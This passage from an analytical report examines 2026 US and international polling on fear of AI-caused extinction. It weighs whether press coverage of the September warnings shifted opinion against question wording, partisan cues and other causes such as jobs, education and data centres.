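This is evidence against the idea that extinction coverage affects everyone the same way. Conservatives had plenty of chances to see the warnings. Fox News covered them heavily in September 2026, and Allaham and colleagues' examples from before 2025 suggest that right-leaning outlets gave more attention than left-leaning ones to AI that could kill on a mass scale. If the number of stories determined what people believed, conservatives should have become more worried too.

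Coverage could still have influenced liberals, because people judge a warning partly by who gives it. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told people they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The firm tested a campaign message, not news stories, but the result suggests that the same quotation can persuade some readers but not others.

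Politicians may influence opinion as much as the people quoted in the press. Donald Trump has played down fears about AI while in office, which gives his supporters a reason to discount the warnings and his opponents a reason to believe them. If so, the press would be passing on a partisan argument, and readers would be forming their views of AI along party lines.

### Before and after the September warnings

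The best-timed polls give mixed results. *The Economist* and YouGov interviewed Americans on 18 to 21 September, less than two weeks after Coxon resigned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also described growing worry in the week of the warnings. Both reports are consistent with the coverage having a quick effect.

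Answers to a broader question hardly changed. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the figure at 53 per cent in September, after the warnings. Nearly all the increase in pessimism on this question therefore came before Coxon's post.

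These results are compatible. A nurse who hears that AI might kill everyone could take the risks more seriously without changing her mind about the software that helps with her paperwork.

Polls show that a large majority thought AI was moving too fast months before the September warnings. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71 per cent held this view. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 per cent gave the same answer to AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC. Without the May poll, the October result could be mistaken for a reaction to the warnings. The two pollsters used different methods, so the lower figure in October doesn't mean that people had calmed down.

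### How wording changes the answer

Polls taken only once can't show whether opinion has changed, but comparing them can show how much the answers depend on the question. *The Argument*, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). *Politico* asked 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September how large the risk of AI destroying humanity was, and *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) gives the detailed results. The table compares these two polls with YouGov's and Quinnipiac's.

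| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Argument*, in Jain | May to June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | March to April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
| *Politico*, in The Express Tribune | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
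| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The two higher figures date from after the warnings, so some of the difference may be a real change in opinion. But the wording also gets easier to agree with from top to bottom. "Likely" suggests a better than even chance, while a "moderate" risk could mean one in twenty. Quinnipiac's question includes both "could" and "potentially", and something can threaten human survival without ending it. When YouGov used similarly cautious wording in August 2023, about three-quarters of Democrats and Republicans agreed, so Quinnipiac's 73 per cent may not be an increase.

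A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the word "concerned" in YouGov's question mixes up how probable people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible.

The choice of answers offered also affects the results. In April, 18 per cent of people told YouGov they weren't sure, whereas only 2 per cent had no opinion in Quinnipiac's poll. Leaving those people out of both polls narrows the gap between them from 28 points to about 20. The same pollster can also get very different results within a month. In early March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 16 per cent of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely positive. At the start of April, 31 per cent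 expected very or somewhat positive effects. The negative share was almost the same both times, but in March people could also answer that the effects would be equally positive and negative, and 27 per cent did.

Reporters then changed the wording again. In *Politico*'s poll, 17 per cent thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, a total of 63 per cent. *Politico* called this a "real possibility", as quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Common Dreams reported the estimate of risk as fear in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026) went further with the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. In April, when YouGov let people choose words for their feelings about AI, 23 per cent picked "scared"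 and 54 per cent "cautious".

### Why the trend can't identify the cause

Even if worry about extinction rose after September's coverage, the coverage would be only one of several possible causes, because Americans' experience of AI was changing in many other ways.

More people were also using AI, and regular users are more hopeful about it than others. In June 2025, 51 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly told YouGov that its effects on society would be positive, compared with 26 per cent of all Americans. Wider use alone should probably have improved opinion, but opinion worsened, so something else must have outweighed the benefits people saw. Concern about education may be one cause. The share of people who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

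Jobs are another concern. Semafor reported from the Bentley-Gallup survey that nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. But job fears don't closely follow worry about extinction. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48 to 31 per cent, while worry about extinction was beginning to rise. By April 2026 both had gone up.

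Data centres had also become a political fight in many towns. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* mentions that debate as background to its survey, in which 42 per cent expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade and 17 per cent positively. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who thought the leaders of AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37 to 47 per cent in a year. These changes may have made people more receptive to stories about extinction, but they could also have made people gloomier without any such stories.

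Public opinion can also influence the press. Editors notice what worries their audience, and news organisations commission polls because a subject is already in the news. *Politico*, CBS News and the Associated Press all published polls on AI within a month of Coxon's resignation. When a question is written for such a moment, there is often no earlier result to compare it with, and the new result becomes another news story about how frightened people are.

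A link between how much AI news people read and what they think of AI would be better evidence of the press's influence than a national trend. In the late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs reported, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 per cent overall. This group had probably read more about AI than most people, so news coverage could explain the difference. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and some of the group may have learned about AI at work or from books.

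To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after a burst of coverage and record which stories each person saw. If worry rose more among those who saw the extinction stories than among similar people who did not, the case that the press influenced opinion would be much stronger.

### Extinction compared with present harms

Far more Americans worry about AI's present harms than about extinction. In YouGov's survey of April 2026, 81 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about deepfakes, and the same share about the loss of privacy. Seventy-six per cent were concerned about AI replacing human jobs, and 45 per cent about the end of the human race. The gap was wider for strong concern, with 63 per cent of Americans very concerned about deepfakes and 18 per cent about extinction.

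In September, when extinction warnings were still recent, Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents that act on their own. Fifty-two per cent chose the first and 33 per cent the second. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans did worry that AI would harm people by itself, but wanted to slow its development, not stop it.

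The trends also do not suggest that worry about extinction replaces worry about immediate risks. Between March and June 2025, as concern about extinction rose, the share of respondents who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 per cent, and more people worried about dependence on technology. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which extinction headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate risks.

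Worry about extinction also had little effect on people's political priorities before September. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not name it. Perhaps they thought politicians could do nothing about it, or perhaps "likely" was an easy answer to give a pollster. If extinction coverage has an agenda-setting effect, that 6 per cent should rise.

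### Other countries

Most of these polls surveyed Americans, who are more pessimistic about AI than people in some other regions, so they are a poor guide to opinion worldwide. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35 per cent called it negative and 10 per cent positive. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

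Extinction warnings travel easily between countries. Indian broadcasters, for example, reported Coxon's and Hubinger's posts within days. The regional differences are therefore a reason to doubt that the warnings have the same effect everywhere. The differences may depend more on whether people expect AI to raise their incomes or take their jobs. Ipsos asked about AI in general, so its figures can't show whether people in Asia are also less afraid of extinction.
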